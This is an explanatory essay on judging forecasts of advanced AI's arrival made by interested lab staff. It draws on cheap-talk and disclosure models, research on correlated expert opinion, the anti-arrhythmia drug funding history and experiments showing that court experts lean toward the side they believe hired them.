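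Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2030 and the start of 2054, and that Paul knows the date. The outsider wants to know it too, but Paul wants the outsider to believe a date two years earlier. Paul faces no penalty for a false report, and both of them know all this. If the outsider believed Paul's dates, Paul would name a date two years early. If the outsider added two years to compensate, Paul would name a date four years early. The outsider therefore can't infer the true date from any exact date Paul gives.

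Paul can still credibly say either "before 2046" or "after 2046". An outsider who hears "before 2046" will guess the middle of that interval, 2038, and one who hears "after 2046" will guess 2050. If the true date is exactly 2046, Paul would like the outsider to believe 2044, which is six years from both guesses, so he doesn't mind which he says. If the true date is earlier, he prefers "before", and if it is later, he prefers "after". He has no reason to lie, because both statements are too vague to shift the outsider's guess by only the two years he wants.

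The same calculation for other sizes of bias gives the most that Paul can convey:

| How much too early Paul wants the outsider's date to be | Intervals he can credibly distinguish | Outsider's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | any exact date | 0 years |
| 1 year | 2030–2042, 2042–2050, 2050–2054 | 2.8 years |
| 2 years | 2030–2046, 2046–2054 | 4.0 years |
| 6 years or more | none | 6.9 years |

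If Paul wants to shift the outsider's estimate two years earlier, the outsider's typical error is four years, even though the outsider knows the size of that motive exactly. If the motive is six years or more, the outsider learns nothing from Paul's forecast. The intervals are also wider at the early end, so the statements that suit Paul are vaguer.

Ottaviani and Squintani point out that in this standard theory, where everyone is fully strategic, the receiver can undo any bias in the message, so deception is impossible. A strategic sponsor makes a sophisticated reader's estimate less precise, but it is still right on average. A naive reader, who takes Paul's dates at face value, ends up with exactly the date Paul wants and is always wrong by two years. In this example, that is a smaller error than the sophisticated reader's four years.

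This applies only to deliberate shading. Suppose Paul's lunches with colleagues have made the date he honestly expects two years too early. Because he is sincere, he isn't anticipating anyone's correction, so the outsider can add two years and get the exact date. One sign of deliberate shading is that a person says different things to different audiences, as some stock analysts do.

### What the sponsor left out

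A company can decide which test results to publish, even if it can't easily invent a result that others could check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, illustrates how this affects evidence in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). He imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

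Even if the speaker is telling the truth, the answer depends on how they chose which flips to report. If they picked the three flips before looking, three heads multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the answer is 89%. If they always report three heads when there are at least three to report, we learn only that there were at least three. That happens almost always with one coin and 70% of the time with the other, so the answer is 59%. If they always report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the answer is 6%.

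A sponsored argument is usually closest to the middle case. *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky's companion essay, contrasts a curious inquirer, who looks at the evidence and then writes a conclusion, with an arguer hired to argue for a fixed conclusion. The arguer's conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. The facts in the argument are still evidence, but a listener has to compare them with what a competent arguer would have found if the conclusion were false. In a comment under the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky says the listener's confidence should rise with each point the arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener now knows there are no more points.

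In principle, readers can work out everything a lab withholds if they assume the worst about silence. Suppose every lab scores between 0 and 100 on a test, with all scores equally likely, and can publish its score or keep quiet. If readers assume that quiet labs are average, labs that score above 50 will publish. Readers then realise that the remaining quiet labs average 25, so labs above 25 publish too, and so on until only a lab that scores zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

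This no longer works if readers don't know whether a lab has run the test. If half of the labs haven't, readers can't treat silence as a zero, because a silent lab may have no score to report. The process then stops at about 41. Labs that scored less stay silent, and readers estimate every silent lab's score at 41. Even if only one lab in ten hasn't run the test, labs with scores below 24 can stay silent, because readers can't tell them apart from labs without a score.

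Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary for bringing out all the relevant information if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Without these advantages, competition is not generally enough. Outsiders who read AI forecasts are often poorly informed in this way because they don't know what tests the labs have run.

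Readers may not be sceptical enough either. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran the disclosure game as an experiment. Senders published favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of forecasts about when advanced AI will arrive get almost no feedback until it is too late to learn from it.

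Courts rely on opposed interests because, in theory, one side or the other will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky concedes that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but many real questions have more. For example, a debate about timelines between someone who says 2030 and someone who says never may not bring out the best case for 2045.

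The essay also warns against using selective reporting as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows the best arguments for "late" has no reason to assume there are more just because a lab has published a good one for "soon".

### Sincere advisers leave things out too

This withholding can happen without a sponsor. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an adviser who, like the decision maker, wants a decision that matches the truth, but who starts from a different opinion. The more effort the adviser puts into looking for evidence, the more likely they are to find some. They can then disclose it or keep quiet, but can't falsify it.

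Suppose an outsider expects advanced AI in 2040 and Maria expects it in 2030, and each thinks their own date has a typical error of ten years. Maria may find a result with the same typical error, in which case either of them, on learning of it, should move halfway from their old date to the date it suggests. If it suggests 2050, Maria moves to 2040. If she discloses it, the outsider will move to 2045, which she now thinks is five years too late. If she says nothing, the outsider will stay at 2040, the date she now believes, so she keeps quiet for what she sees as the outsider's own good.

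She hides only some of the results that go against her. Suppose the outsider would stay at 2040 if she said nothing. A result that suggests 2070 would move her own estimate to 2050, and she would rather the outsider believed 2055 than 2040, so she would disclose it. She would withhold only the results that suggest dates between 2040 and 2060.

The outsider can work this out too, and should treat Maria's silence as a sign of "late". If she had an even chance of finding anything, the outsider's estimate should move to about the middle of 2041 when she stays silent. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect, and it shifts the range of results she hides to slightly later dates.

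Maria also works harder because she disagrees with the outsider. An adviser who agreed with the outsider would expect a result to cut the outsider's squared error from 100 to 50, a gain of 50. Maria thinks the outsider is also ten years off, so she expects a result to cut the squared error from 200 to 75. Her gain is 125 even if the outsider would see the result anyway. If only she sees it, she has a further reason to look, worth at least 30 or so on the same scale, because without a result she faces the outsider's suspicion. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that this motive to persuade is quite general. Roughly, when two people start from different opinions, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view on average.

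Che and Kartik conclude that a decision maker who can choose an adviser should pick one who disagrees at least a little. When the disagreement is small, the loss from withheld evidence is negligible compared with the gain from extra effort. But if the adviser's effort is fixed, a like-minded adviser is best.

Their comparison with an adviser who has an ulterior motive applies to Maria and Paul. Suppose Paul agrees with the outsider but, because of his shares, wants the outsider's date to be five years earlier than the evidence supports. After any result, Maria and Paul both want the outsider to choose a date five years earlier than the outsider would alone. If they are equally likely to have found something, they therefore hide the same results, and the outsider should be equally suspicious of their silence. But Paul has less reason to look for evidence, because he doesn't expect it to move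 the outsider toward his preferred date. If the outsider would see the results anyway, Paul's gain from looking is 50, the same as for an adviser with no motive.

A small ulterior motive doesn't reliably help the decision maker the way a small sincere disagreement does. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, the decision maker does worse as the motive grows from zero, and does better again only once the motive is large.

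Many lab staff both hold the belief and own shares. Someone with Maria's opinion and Paul's motive gains 175 from results that everyone can see, but wants the outsider's forecast to be ten years earlier after each result instead of five, and so hides more when the results are private. The ideal adviser in this model expects "soon" but would profit if people believed "late". If the belief and the motive cancel exactly, this adviser discloses everything and still searches harder than a neutral one.

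### Which assumptions matter

In Che and Kartik's model, everyone is equally unsure of their own date, and effort changes only the chance of finding a result, not the kind of result. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022), experts differ in how sure they are. They choose what to look for, and removing more uncertainty takes more effort. Someone who is 90% sure can gain at most 10 percentage points of accuracy by investigating, while someone who is 60% sure can gain up to 40. The more confident expert therefore learns less, and looks mainly into the possibility they already favour.

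The best expert in this model leans the same way as the person who hires them, but less strongly. If that person gives "soon" a probability p, and there are only two possible answers, the ideal expert gives it

√p / (√p + √(1 − p)).

Someone at 70% should choose an expert at about 60%, and someone at 90% should choose one at 75%. Strong disagreement is harmful because it slants the expert's decisions. For the person at 70%, an expert at around 20% investigates but leans so far towards "late" that having no expert would be better. In the 2025 revision, Ilinov and colleagues call the experts' habit confirmatory learning and say the results also hold when the expert only gives advice.

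They suspect that if Che and Kartik's adviser had the same freedom, disagreement would lead the adviser to gather evidence chosen to persuade, rather than more evidence. This seems right for AI. A lab employee who is certain that advanced AI is coming soon has little reason to run the experiment most likely to prove them wrong, so even an outsider who saw every experiment they ran would get a slanted picture.

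Other assumptions change how much the adviser hides. In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, Pei (2015) finds that an adviser who must pay for information before giving advice passes on all of it, probably because nobody pays for details they don't intend to use. Pei also finds that an adviser who wants a larger action can be more precise when recommending one, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model such recommendations are vaguer. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) likewise finds that when the adviser investigates in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport, the receiver learns everything the adviser discovered.

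Which model fits lab staff depends on how they got their information. They learn a good deal of it, such as how the latest model performs, just by being at work. They didn't have to look for this information, so disagreement doesn't prompt extra effort that could make up for whatever they withhold. When the information comes from experiments they chose to run, an outsider should worry more about the experiments they never tried.

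An outsider could avoid both problems by asking someone with no stake, but that person will usually know less. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. Consulting both isn't always best. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first have to drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. The leader does better to drop the informed adviser instead only when the bias is larger still.

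## How many independent opinions are there in a group that agrees?

An outsider usually hears that nearly everyone at a company agrees, not just what one Maria or one Paul thinks. In the earlier example, two honest colleagues who both say "soon" are together worth 4 if one copied the other, and 16 if their errors are independent. For a hundred colleagues the range is 4 to 4¹⁰⁰, so the value of their agreement depends almost entirely on how far they make the same mistakes.

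### A hundred forecasts with a shared error

The sum is easiest for dates. Suppose n forecasters are equally good, each with a typical error of five years (a variance of 25), and the errors of any two of them correlate at r. We can split each person's error into a shared error, which is the same for everyone and has a variance of 25r, and a private error with a variance of 25(1 − r). Averaging the forecasts shrinks the private errors, because they partly cancel, but does nothing to the shared one:

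variance of the average = 25r + 25(1 − r) / n.

The average of m independent forecasters would have a variance of 25 / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number depends only on n and r, not on the five-year typical error. As n grows, it approaches 1 / r but never exceeds it. With r = 0.5, no group, however large, counts for more than two independent experts. A hundred such forecasters reduce the typical error from 5 years to 3.55, and two independent ones would reduce it to 3.54.

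| Correlation of errors (r) | 2 experts are worth | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Most of the loss of independent opinions happens at low correlations. A correlation of 0.1, which few people would notice in practice, already makes 100 experts equivalent to only about 9 independent ones.

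The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which describes the upper limits as "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) finds that one more expert usually adds very little when correlated with those already consulted, a result it calls surprising. At r = 0.5, the 101st member of the group adds about 0.0002 of an independent expert. An equally good outsider whose errors are independent of the group's adds a whole expert, and one whose typical error is twice as large still adds a quarter. The listener gets this benefit only by giving the outsider much more weight than any single member. A plain average of forecasts from 100 members and the equally good outsider is equivalent to only 2.02 independent experts, while the best weighting is equivalent to 2.98.

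### Finding r

The measured correlations between experts that Broomell and Budescu collect in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* are high. In one study, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages it would sell in a year, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Broomell and Budescu take this to suggest that it often isn't worth consulting many experts.

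These are correlations between judgments, but the effective number depends on correlations between errors. Good judges agree partly because they are all correct. Suppose the true values vary from case to case with a variance of 75, and each judge adds an independent error with a variance of 25. Their judgments then correlate at 75 / 100 = 0.75. Putting 0.75 into the formula would imply that no group is worth more than 1.33 experts, but ten of these judges are worth ten because their errors are independent. So we can't get r from the published figures, although they do show that experts can look very alike.

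Measuring r properly requires many past forecasts with known outcomes. Even then, the estimates of skill and correlation contain errors, and *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* gives these errors as one possible reason that simpler methods of combining forecasts often do better. Forecasts of the arrival of advanced AI have no known outcomes, so any value of r for them is a guess.

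The spread of forecasts within a group reflects only the private errors, so it can't be used on its own to estimate r. If forecasts in a poll scatter by about 3.5 years around their average, they could equally come from people with a typical error of 3.5 years and no shared error, a typical error of 5 years and r = 0.5, or a typical error of 11 years and r = 0.9.

An outsider can do better when they know what the group has in common. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies what a listener should conclude from experts who share information, and reports some surprising effects. The following example, with invented numbers, shows one. A hundred forecasters have all seen the same published test result, and each has also run one private experiment. Each result on its own suggests a date with a variance of 50. Each forecaster averages their two dates, which gives a variance of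 25 and r = 0.5. The published result alone suggests 2040, and the forecasters' average is 2035.

The outsider should reject both dates and estimate about 2030, which is earlier than the experts' own average. Every forecast is halfway between 2040 and the forecaster's own experiment, so the experiments must average 2030. There are a hundred experiments and only one test result, so the experiments should get nearly all the weight. Weighted this way, the hundred forecasts are as informative as those of about 50 independent experts. The plain average is only as informative as two, because it gives the one test result as much weight as all the experiments together.

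This works only because the shared item is public. An outsider can't subtract an internal result that everyone at the company has seen and nobody outside has, so the group again counts as two experts. Publishing the result would inform outsiders directly and also make the staff's forecasts more informative.

### Gurus and followers

Philosophers have argued about the extreme case, in which one person simply takes over another's opinion. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose the guru says "soon" and a follower says "soon" too. The likelihood ratio of the two reports together is the guru's own ratio multiplied by

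P(follower agrees, if the guru is right) / P(follower agrees, if the guru is wrong).

A slavish follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second factor is 1 / 1 and the follower adds nothing. A follower who agrees only 70% of the time also adds nothing if they are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong, because the factor is then 0.7 / 0.7, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

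A second person's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to accept the first person's view when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have reached the view by a separate route, such as their own experiment, or may have listened to the first person's reasons, looked for flaws the first person had missed, and found none that held up. A colleague who always accepts the guru's correct answers and catches half of his mistakes has a factor of 1 / 0.5 = 2. Combined with the guru's factor of 4, that gives 4 × 2 = 8, the same as one and a half independent experts.

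So the majority can have the weaker evidence. If a guru and ten slavish followers say "soon" while two independent experts say "late", the evidence favours "late" by 16 to 4, even though "soon" wins the vote eleven to two. Goldman makes the same point with creation scientists, who would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener who knows nothing about how experts are connected may treat their opinions as independent until there is reason to think otherwise, and so count each opinion separately by default. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field so often learn from the same third parties. For colleagues at one company, it seems clearly better not to assume independence.

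Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle behind the guru argument and offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. His main objection, as Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate, is that Goldman holds the guru's reliability fixed, although a listener usually isn't sure of it. If sensible people follow the guru, that is evidence that he is reliable, even if they lack his expertise. For example, people who are poor at forecasting the weather may still be good at judging forecasters.

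Suppose the guru is either right 80% of the time or no better than a coin, and the listener thinks the two equally likely. His "soon" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. Suppose also that a certain person would follow him with probability 0.9 if he were reliable and 0.3 if he weren't. Learning that she follows him raises the chance that he is reliable to 75%, and the likelihood ratio to about 2.6. So Coady is right that a follower can add something. But the gain is limited, because even a million followers could only convince the listener that the guru is reliable, which would raise the ratio to 4. There is no gain if they follow him because he says "soon", which is what self-selection would lead us to expect.

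Barnett's *Belief Dependence* shows that a follower's agreement adds no evidence once we know his opinion of the person he follows. In Barnett's example, a student, Chad, checks that his classmate Beth is good at logic and then copies her exam answer. Chad's favourable opinion of Beth is some evidence for her answer. But if we already know that opinion, her answer is just as likely to be right whether Chad copies it or stays at home ill.

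Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people answer in turn after hearing the earlier answers. Suppose as before that everyone's evidence is right 80% of the time. The first person says "soon", and so does the second, whose evidence agrees. The third person's evidence points to "late", but two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so she sensibly says "soon". Everyone after her is in the same position, so a hundred people end up saying "soon". Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 16, and if the truth is "late", there was a 4% chance of this happening. From the third person onwards, each was a non-discriminating reflector without being slavish, since each did the best they could with what they had heard.

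Jennifer Lackey made a more radical objection in 2013, which Barnett sets out and answers. Both sides in the debate about disagreement had accepted that wholly dependent opinions add nothing, and Elga had called something close to this completely uncontroversial. Lackey replied that no account of dependence makes this true among equally competent people. If the second person relied on the first critically, checking the source and watching for signs of error, her agreement counts. Her agreement doesn't count if she parroted him, but that is because parroting is irrational, so she was never his equal as a thinker.

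Barnett imagines two methods for telling a chick's sex. Dawn uses its head movements, and millions of other people use its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chick is female and the millions say it is male, a listener should think the two equally likely, even though everyone is rational and equally reliable and the millions may never have met. The millions count as one opinion because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all give the same answer.

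Barnett tests for dependence by asking whether we could have predicted the second opinion from the first. He defines full independence as conditional independence. His test also catches dependence that looks harmless. Someone who always adopts the majority view of three friends may be the most reliable of the four, but adds nothing for a listener who has already heard the other three. Similarly, a forecaster who publishes the median of other people's forecasts adds nothing for a reader who has already seen them.

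Lackey's distinction between critical and uncritical reliance still matters, since a colleague who catches half of the guru's mistakes is worth more than one who only repeats what the guru says. But the chicken example shows that careful, blameless people can share an error without relying on one another. This is probably the more serious problem for lab staff. If a thousand of them all forecast by extending the same trend line, they are using only one method and can all make the same error.

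### Copying, common evidence and common recruitment

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out in *The problem of dependency* that direct communication, shared evidence and shared background can all produce the same correlation between people's opinions. An outsider who sees only the correlation can't tell which of these caused it, though each calls for a different response.

When people have copied an opinion from each other, the outsider should find the original source and count it once. This is hard in an office where everyone talks to everyone. Pilditch and colleagues show that the standard tools for Bayesian reasoning, which work well for a handful of sources, can't currently represent even a small network of people who share information with each other.

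Common evidence is often less worrying, and it is harmless if it is good enough. Suppose an internal test result points the right way 90% of the time, and each employee reads it correctly 80% of the time, with independent misreadings. One employee's "soon" is worth 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8. As more employees give their readings and most say "soon", a misreading becomes less likely to explain their agreement, and the total rises towards 9, the value of the result itself. It can't go higher, because the result may be misleading even if they read it correctly. If the result were right 99.9% of the time, the ceiling would be 999, and it would hardly matter that the employees had all looked at the same thing.

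The effective number can mislead when comparing groups because it doesn't account for how accurate each group's members are. A hundred insiders with a typical error of one year and r = 0.9 count as only 1.1 independent insiders, but their average is off by about 0.95 years. Twenty fully independent outsiders with a typical error of five years count as twenty, but their average is off by about 1.1 years. The insiders are the better guide, provided their shared evidence bears on the date. Seeing this year's model up close is excellent evidence about that model, but extrapolating from it to 2030 may rest on a shared guess.

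Experts who weigh the same evidence differently can still make highly correlated forecasts. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert forms a weighted average of several clues. Suppose there are two clues, say computing power and test scores, which correlate at 0.5. One expert gives the first twice the weight of the second, and the other does the reverse. If neither makes random errors, their forecasts correlate at 0.93. According to Pilditch and colleagues, experiments find that laypeople underestimate how much shared evidence reduces the value of a second source, though they seem to judge the effect of shared backgrounds better.

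Common recruitment is a problem mainly because usually nobody knows how strong the company's filter is. If its effects were known exactly, each member's report would be weaker, as in the example where a member's "soon" was worth 2.2 instead of 4, but the values of two reports would still multiply. When the filter's strength is unknown, the same uncertainty affects every member's report. Suppose staff members' private errors have a standard deviation of five years, and recruitment has pulled all their dates earlier by some common amount. An outsider corrects for the likely pull, but the error in that correction also has a standard deviation of five years. The shared and private variances are then both 25, so r = 0.5, and polling the entire staff still leaves a standard error of at least five years.

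For yes-or-no questions, this can make unanimity weaker evidence than a single opinion. Suppose the company either ignores candidates' beliefs or hires only people whose evidence points to "soon", and the outsider thinks these equally likely. One employee who says "soon" favours "soon" by 1.5 to 1. Two who agree favour it by about 1.6 to 1, but five out of five favour it by only 1.3 to 1, and ten out of ten by 1.1 to 1. Each further "soon" makes the outsider surer that the company hires only believers, in which case the answers are worthless as evidence. If nine say "soon" and one says "late", the company can't be filtering, so the answers are independent and together favour "soon" by 4⁸, or about 65,000, to 1. Real companies filter imperfectly, so a real dissenter proves much less, but an outsider should still find a company with some sceptics on its staff more persuasive than one with none.

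### Heart-rhythm drugs

In all these cases the group already existed, and the outsider only had to work out how its members were connected. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how opinions across a whole research community can become correlated over time even if no one changes their mind because of money.

Their example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, and many doctors believed that suppressing them with drugs would prevent the attacks. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs sometimes made the heartbeat worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic, and judged the drugs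 by whether the irregular beats went away. They could measure that in days or weeks, while measuring survival took years and cost far more.

Drug companies preferred to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting deaths would be unreasonably expensive, and another that Lown's system for grading patients was unsuitable for research. Researchers with other views attended but weren't given speaking slots. When Winkle later noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept to the convenient measure kept their funding, published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels.

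Results from a large randomised trial, reported in 1989, showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' chance of dying. They are estimated to have caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth passes the test that separates Maria from Paul. Holman and Bruner found no difference between the methods he favoured in 1978, before the companies supported him, and those he used in 1986. Several company-funded researchers also helped to lead the trial that exposed the drugs' harms. The companies chose people for the views they already held and then gave them the means to spread those views. The money may still have made some researchers slower to change their minds, and one episode, told largely from a single journalistic history, can't rule that out. Holman and Bruner therefore also built a simulation in which funding has no effect on anyone's judgment.

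### Twenty incorruptible researchers

The simulated community has 20 researchers and two options, no drug and the drug. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, so the drug is slightly harmful. But the researchers use different measures of doing well, so each has their own pair of success rates, which the simulation draws at random from around 50% and 45%. Some methods therefore make the drug look better than no drug. The simulation then repeats four steps:

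1. Each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they currently think is better.
2. They all update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. The company pays for extra trials, 20 or 100 a round, by every researcher whose methods give the drug a success rate above 48%.
4. With a probability of 2%, one researcher leaves. The newcomer takes over the methods of an existing researcher, and is more likely to learn from one who runs many trials.

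The third step damages both the shared evidence and the training of newcomers. Suppose each of the 20 would normally run 75 trials per round, and the company funds 100 more for each of the five who qualify for its money. Those five then produce 875 of the 2,000 trials in each round, or 44% of the evidence that everyone learns from. They also train 44% of the newcomers, whose methods are likely to qualify for company money too.

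Holman and Bruner found that company funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made this worse. The effect depends on researchers using different methods, because if they all use the same ones, the company has no reason to pick one researcher over another for funding. Some variety of method does harm even without a company, because some researchers honestly get the wrong answer and pass their methods on.

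Whether public money restores the balance depends on who receives it. In one version, a public agency rewards productivity by supporting everyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. Suppose two researchers would each run 60. The company funds 20 more for the one whose methods suit it, so she reaches 80 and qualifies for public money too. The other gets nothing from either. The agency has unintentionally amplified the company's choice. When the agency ignored company-funded trials in deciding who qualified, its money made the community considerably more accurate. Many of the real company-funded cardiologists also held public grants.

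### Does the result survive other assumptions?

The assumption that the company knows from the start how much each researcher's methods favor it looks especially generous to the company. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that this assumption was driving the result and expected the bias to weaken without it. In their simulation of 100 scientists, the company knows nothing at first. It funds people partly at random, sees what they find, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it likes. The company still disrupted the consensus, and when methods varied a lot, it could move the community to the wrong conclusion.

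In this version each scientist keeps the same methods throughout, so the company can produce the effect just by influencing which studies get done, without newcomers learning from the best-funded people. But only funded studies count as evidence in the model, so a sole funder controls everything anyone learns, which makes the company's success less surprising. The runs with a second funder are more realistic. When another agency funded scientists at random, the company needed a more varied community before it could move the consensus toward the wrong conclusion.

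Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did not model merit-based funding, so the finding that it can backfire still rests on the original simulation. They doubt the original remedy, which was for the funding agency to ignore company-funded work, because the agency would have to know which work that is and researchers' disclosures are often poor. A lottery doesn't require that knowledge. They point out that most real proposals for lotteries first screen applications for quality, and a screen that counted publications would presumably restore some of the company's influence.

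In both simulations, researchers also pool each other's results as though everyone measured success in the same way. Real scientists argue about methods, as Lown's group did, and a community that discounted results from a doubtful measure would be harder to mislead. We can't tell from either model how much harder. The history suggests that argument alone was not enough, since the two camps knew about each other for a decade and the convenient measure still spread.

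Polling the whole field can recover the balance of opinion when people merely sort themselves into a company, but it doesn't work against this kind of selection. By the mid-1980s, cardiologists without company money were also using the convenient measure, counting heartbeats, so a poll of them would have looked like independent confirmation but carried the same error. An outsider in 1985 would have learned more by asking whether researchers who counted deaths agreed with those who counted heartbeats. Lown's group counted deaths, and it was much more careful about who got the drugs. A poll of AI researchers could mislead in the same way if labs mainly hire and equip people who favour a particular way of measuring progress.

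## How large are selection and influence where both have been measured?

The earlier examples used invented figures for how strictly a company filters its recruits and how many of their reports a sponsor controls. Researchers have collected real figures on court experts, stock analysts and employees who bet on their own company's projects. None of these people were forecasting advanced AI, but events soon showed whether the analysts and employees were right, and psychologists have randomly assigned court experts to a side.

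### Court experts assigned to a side

Murrie and colleagues needed experts who believed that the work was real. According to Pacific Standard, they emailed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, offering free training in two tools for assessing offenders if they would return a few weeks later to score case files at $100 each. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 came back. A retired lawyer told half of them that he was working for the prosecution and half that he was working for the defence. He gave each group a 15-minute talk suited to that side and left. All the experts then scored the same files on real sex offenders, believing that their scores would help decide whether the state should confine these people after their sentences. Only four guessed that the case was made up.

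Because listeners were assigned to talks at random, the two groups should have started with about the same views, so any later difference too large to be chance is due to influence.

The first tool was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), for which an expert has to judge such things as whether an offender is superficially charming. On all three main files, experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave scores about three points higher on average than those who believed the defense had. The second tool, the Static-99R, leaves less to judgment, and the gap between the two sides was smaller. That gap was statistically significant in only one case out of four, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a blog post.

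The largest effect had a d of 0.85. This measure is

d = (prosecution average − defence average) / spread of scores within each side,

so the two averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert scored higher than about 80% of the defence experts. Someone who drew one expert from each side would find the prosecution's score higher 73% of the time, instead of half the time.

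A gap of this size matters most near a threshold. Experts usually treat a PCL-R score of 30 or more as a sign of danger. Suppose that neutral experts would give an offender 29 on average, prosecution experts 1.5 points more, and defence experts 1.5 points less. Suppose also that scores on each side have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which is roughly what a three-point gap and a d of 0.85 imply. Then 56% of prosecution experts would put the offender at 30 or above, compared with 24% of defence experts.

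To gauge how many experts the lawyer influenced, Murrie and colleagues compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court. The prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29% of these pairs. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. On the Static-99R, comparably large gaps appeared in 18% to 20% of pairs.

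These are shares of pairs, and they don't tell us the share of experts. With the same spread of 3.5 points, suppose that every expert leaned 1.5 points towards the supposed client. The prosecution would then be more than six points higher in about 27% of pairs. Now suppose instead that one expert in four leaned by six points and the others didn't lean at all. The gap would still average three points, and the share of pairs would still be about 27%. (Experts who scatter this widely would produce 11% even with no influence, so some of the 29% is probably ordinary disagreement.)

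How much an outsider should discount a prosecution expert's score depends on whether every such expert leans by 1.5 points or one in four leans by six. If they all lean equally, subtracting 1.5 makes the score as informative as a neutral expert's. If only one in four leans, the outsider can't tell who leaned, and a corrected score deserves only about 45% of the weight of a neutral one. In the Association for Psychological Science's account, Murrie says that not every expert showed biased scoring, which is closer to the second case.

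The 0.85 is the gap between two groups who each thought they had a client, not between influenced and neutral experts. If the two sides pulled equally, each group ended up only about 0.4 from where neutral experts would have been. But the pressure was very mild. The experts got a short talk from a stranger and a few hundred dollars, whereas experts in real cases may work with the same lawyers for years.

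The size of the effect also depends on what researchers measure. In McAuliff and Arter's experiment, the supposed client biased experts' planned testimony but did not significantly affect their ratings of the child's accuracy or the quality of the police interview, so the ratings alone would have suggested no influence.

### Which experts would take the work

Random assignment leaves out experts' own choices. To measure some of these, Neal posted a survey to 962 psychologists with forensic interests and analysed the answers of 206 who practised where the death penalty was in force. They said which parties they would work for in a capital case and completed a 15-item scale of support for the death penalty, which runs from 1 to 9.

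| Would accept capital cases from | Experts | Share | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defence only, or the defence and the court | 18 | 9% | 2.04 |
| The prosecution only, or the prosecution and the court | 0 | 0% | – |
| The court only | 6 | 3% | 3.24 |
| All three | 140 | 68% | 3.33 |
| Nobody | 42 | 20% | 2.69 |

The 18 experts who would turn down only the prosecution opposed the death penalty much more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. The gap has a d of about 1.1, which is larger than any that Murrie and colleagues found. But the 18 were a small part of the defence's pool, so the pools available to the two sides differed by only about 0.12 standard deviations. Average support for the death penalty was 3.18 among the 158 experts willing to work for the defence and 3.33 among the 140 willing to work for the prosecution.

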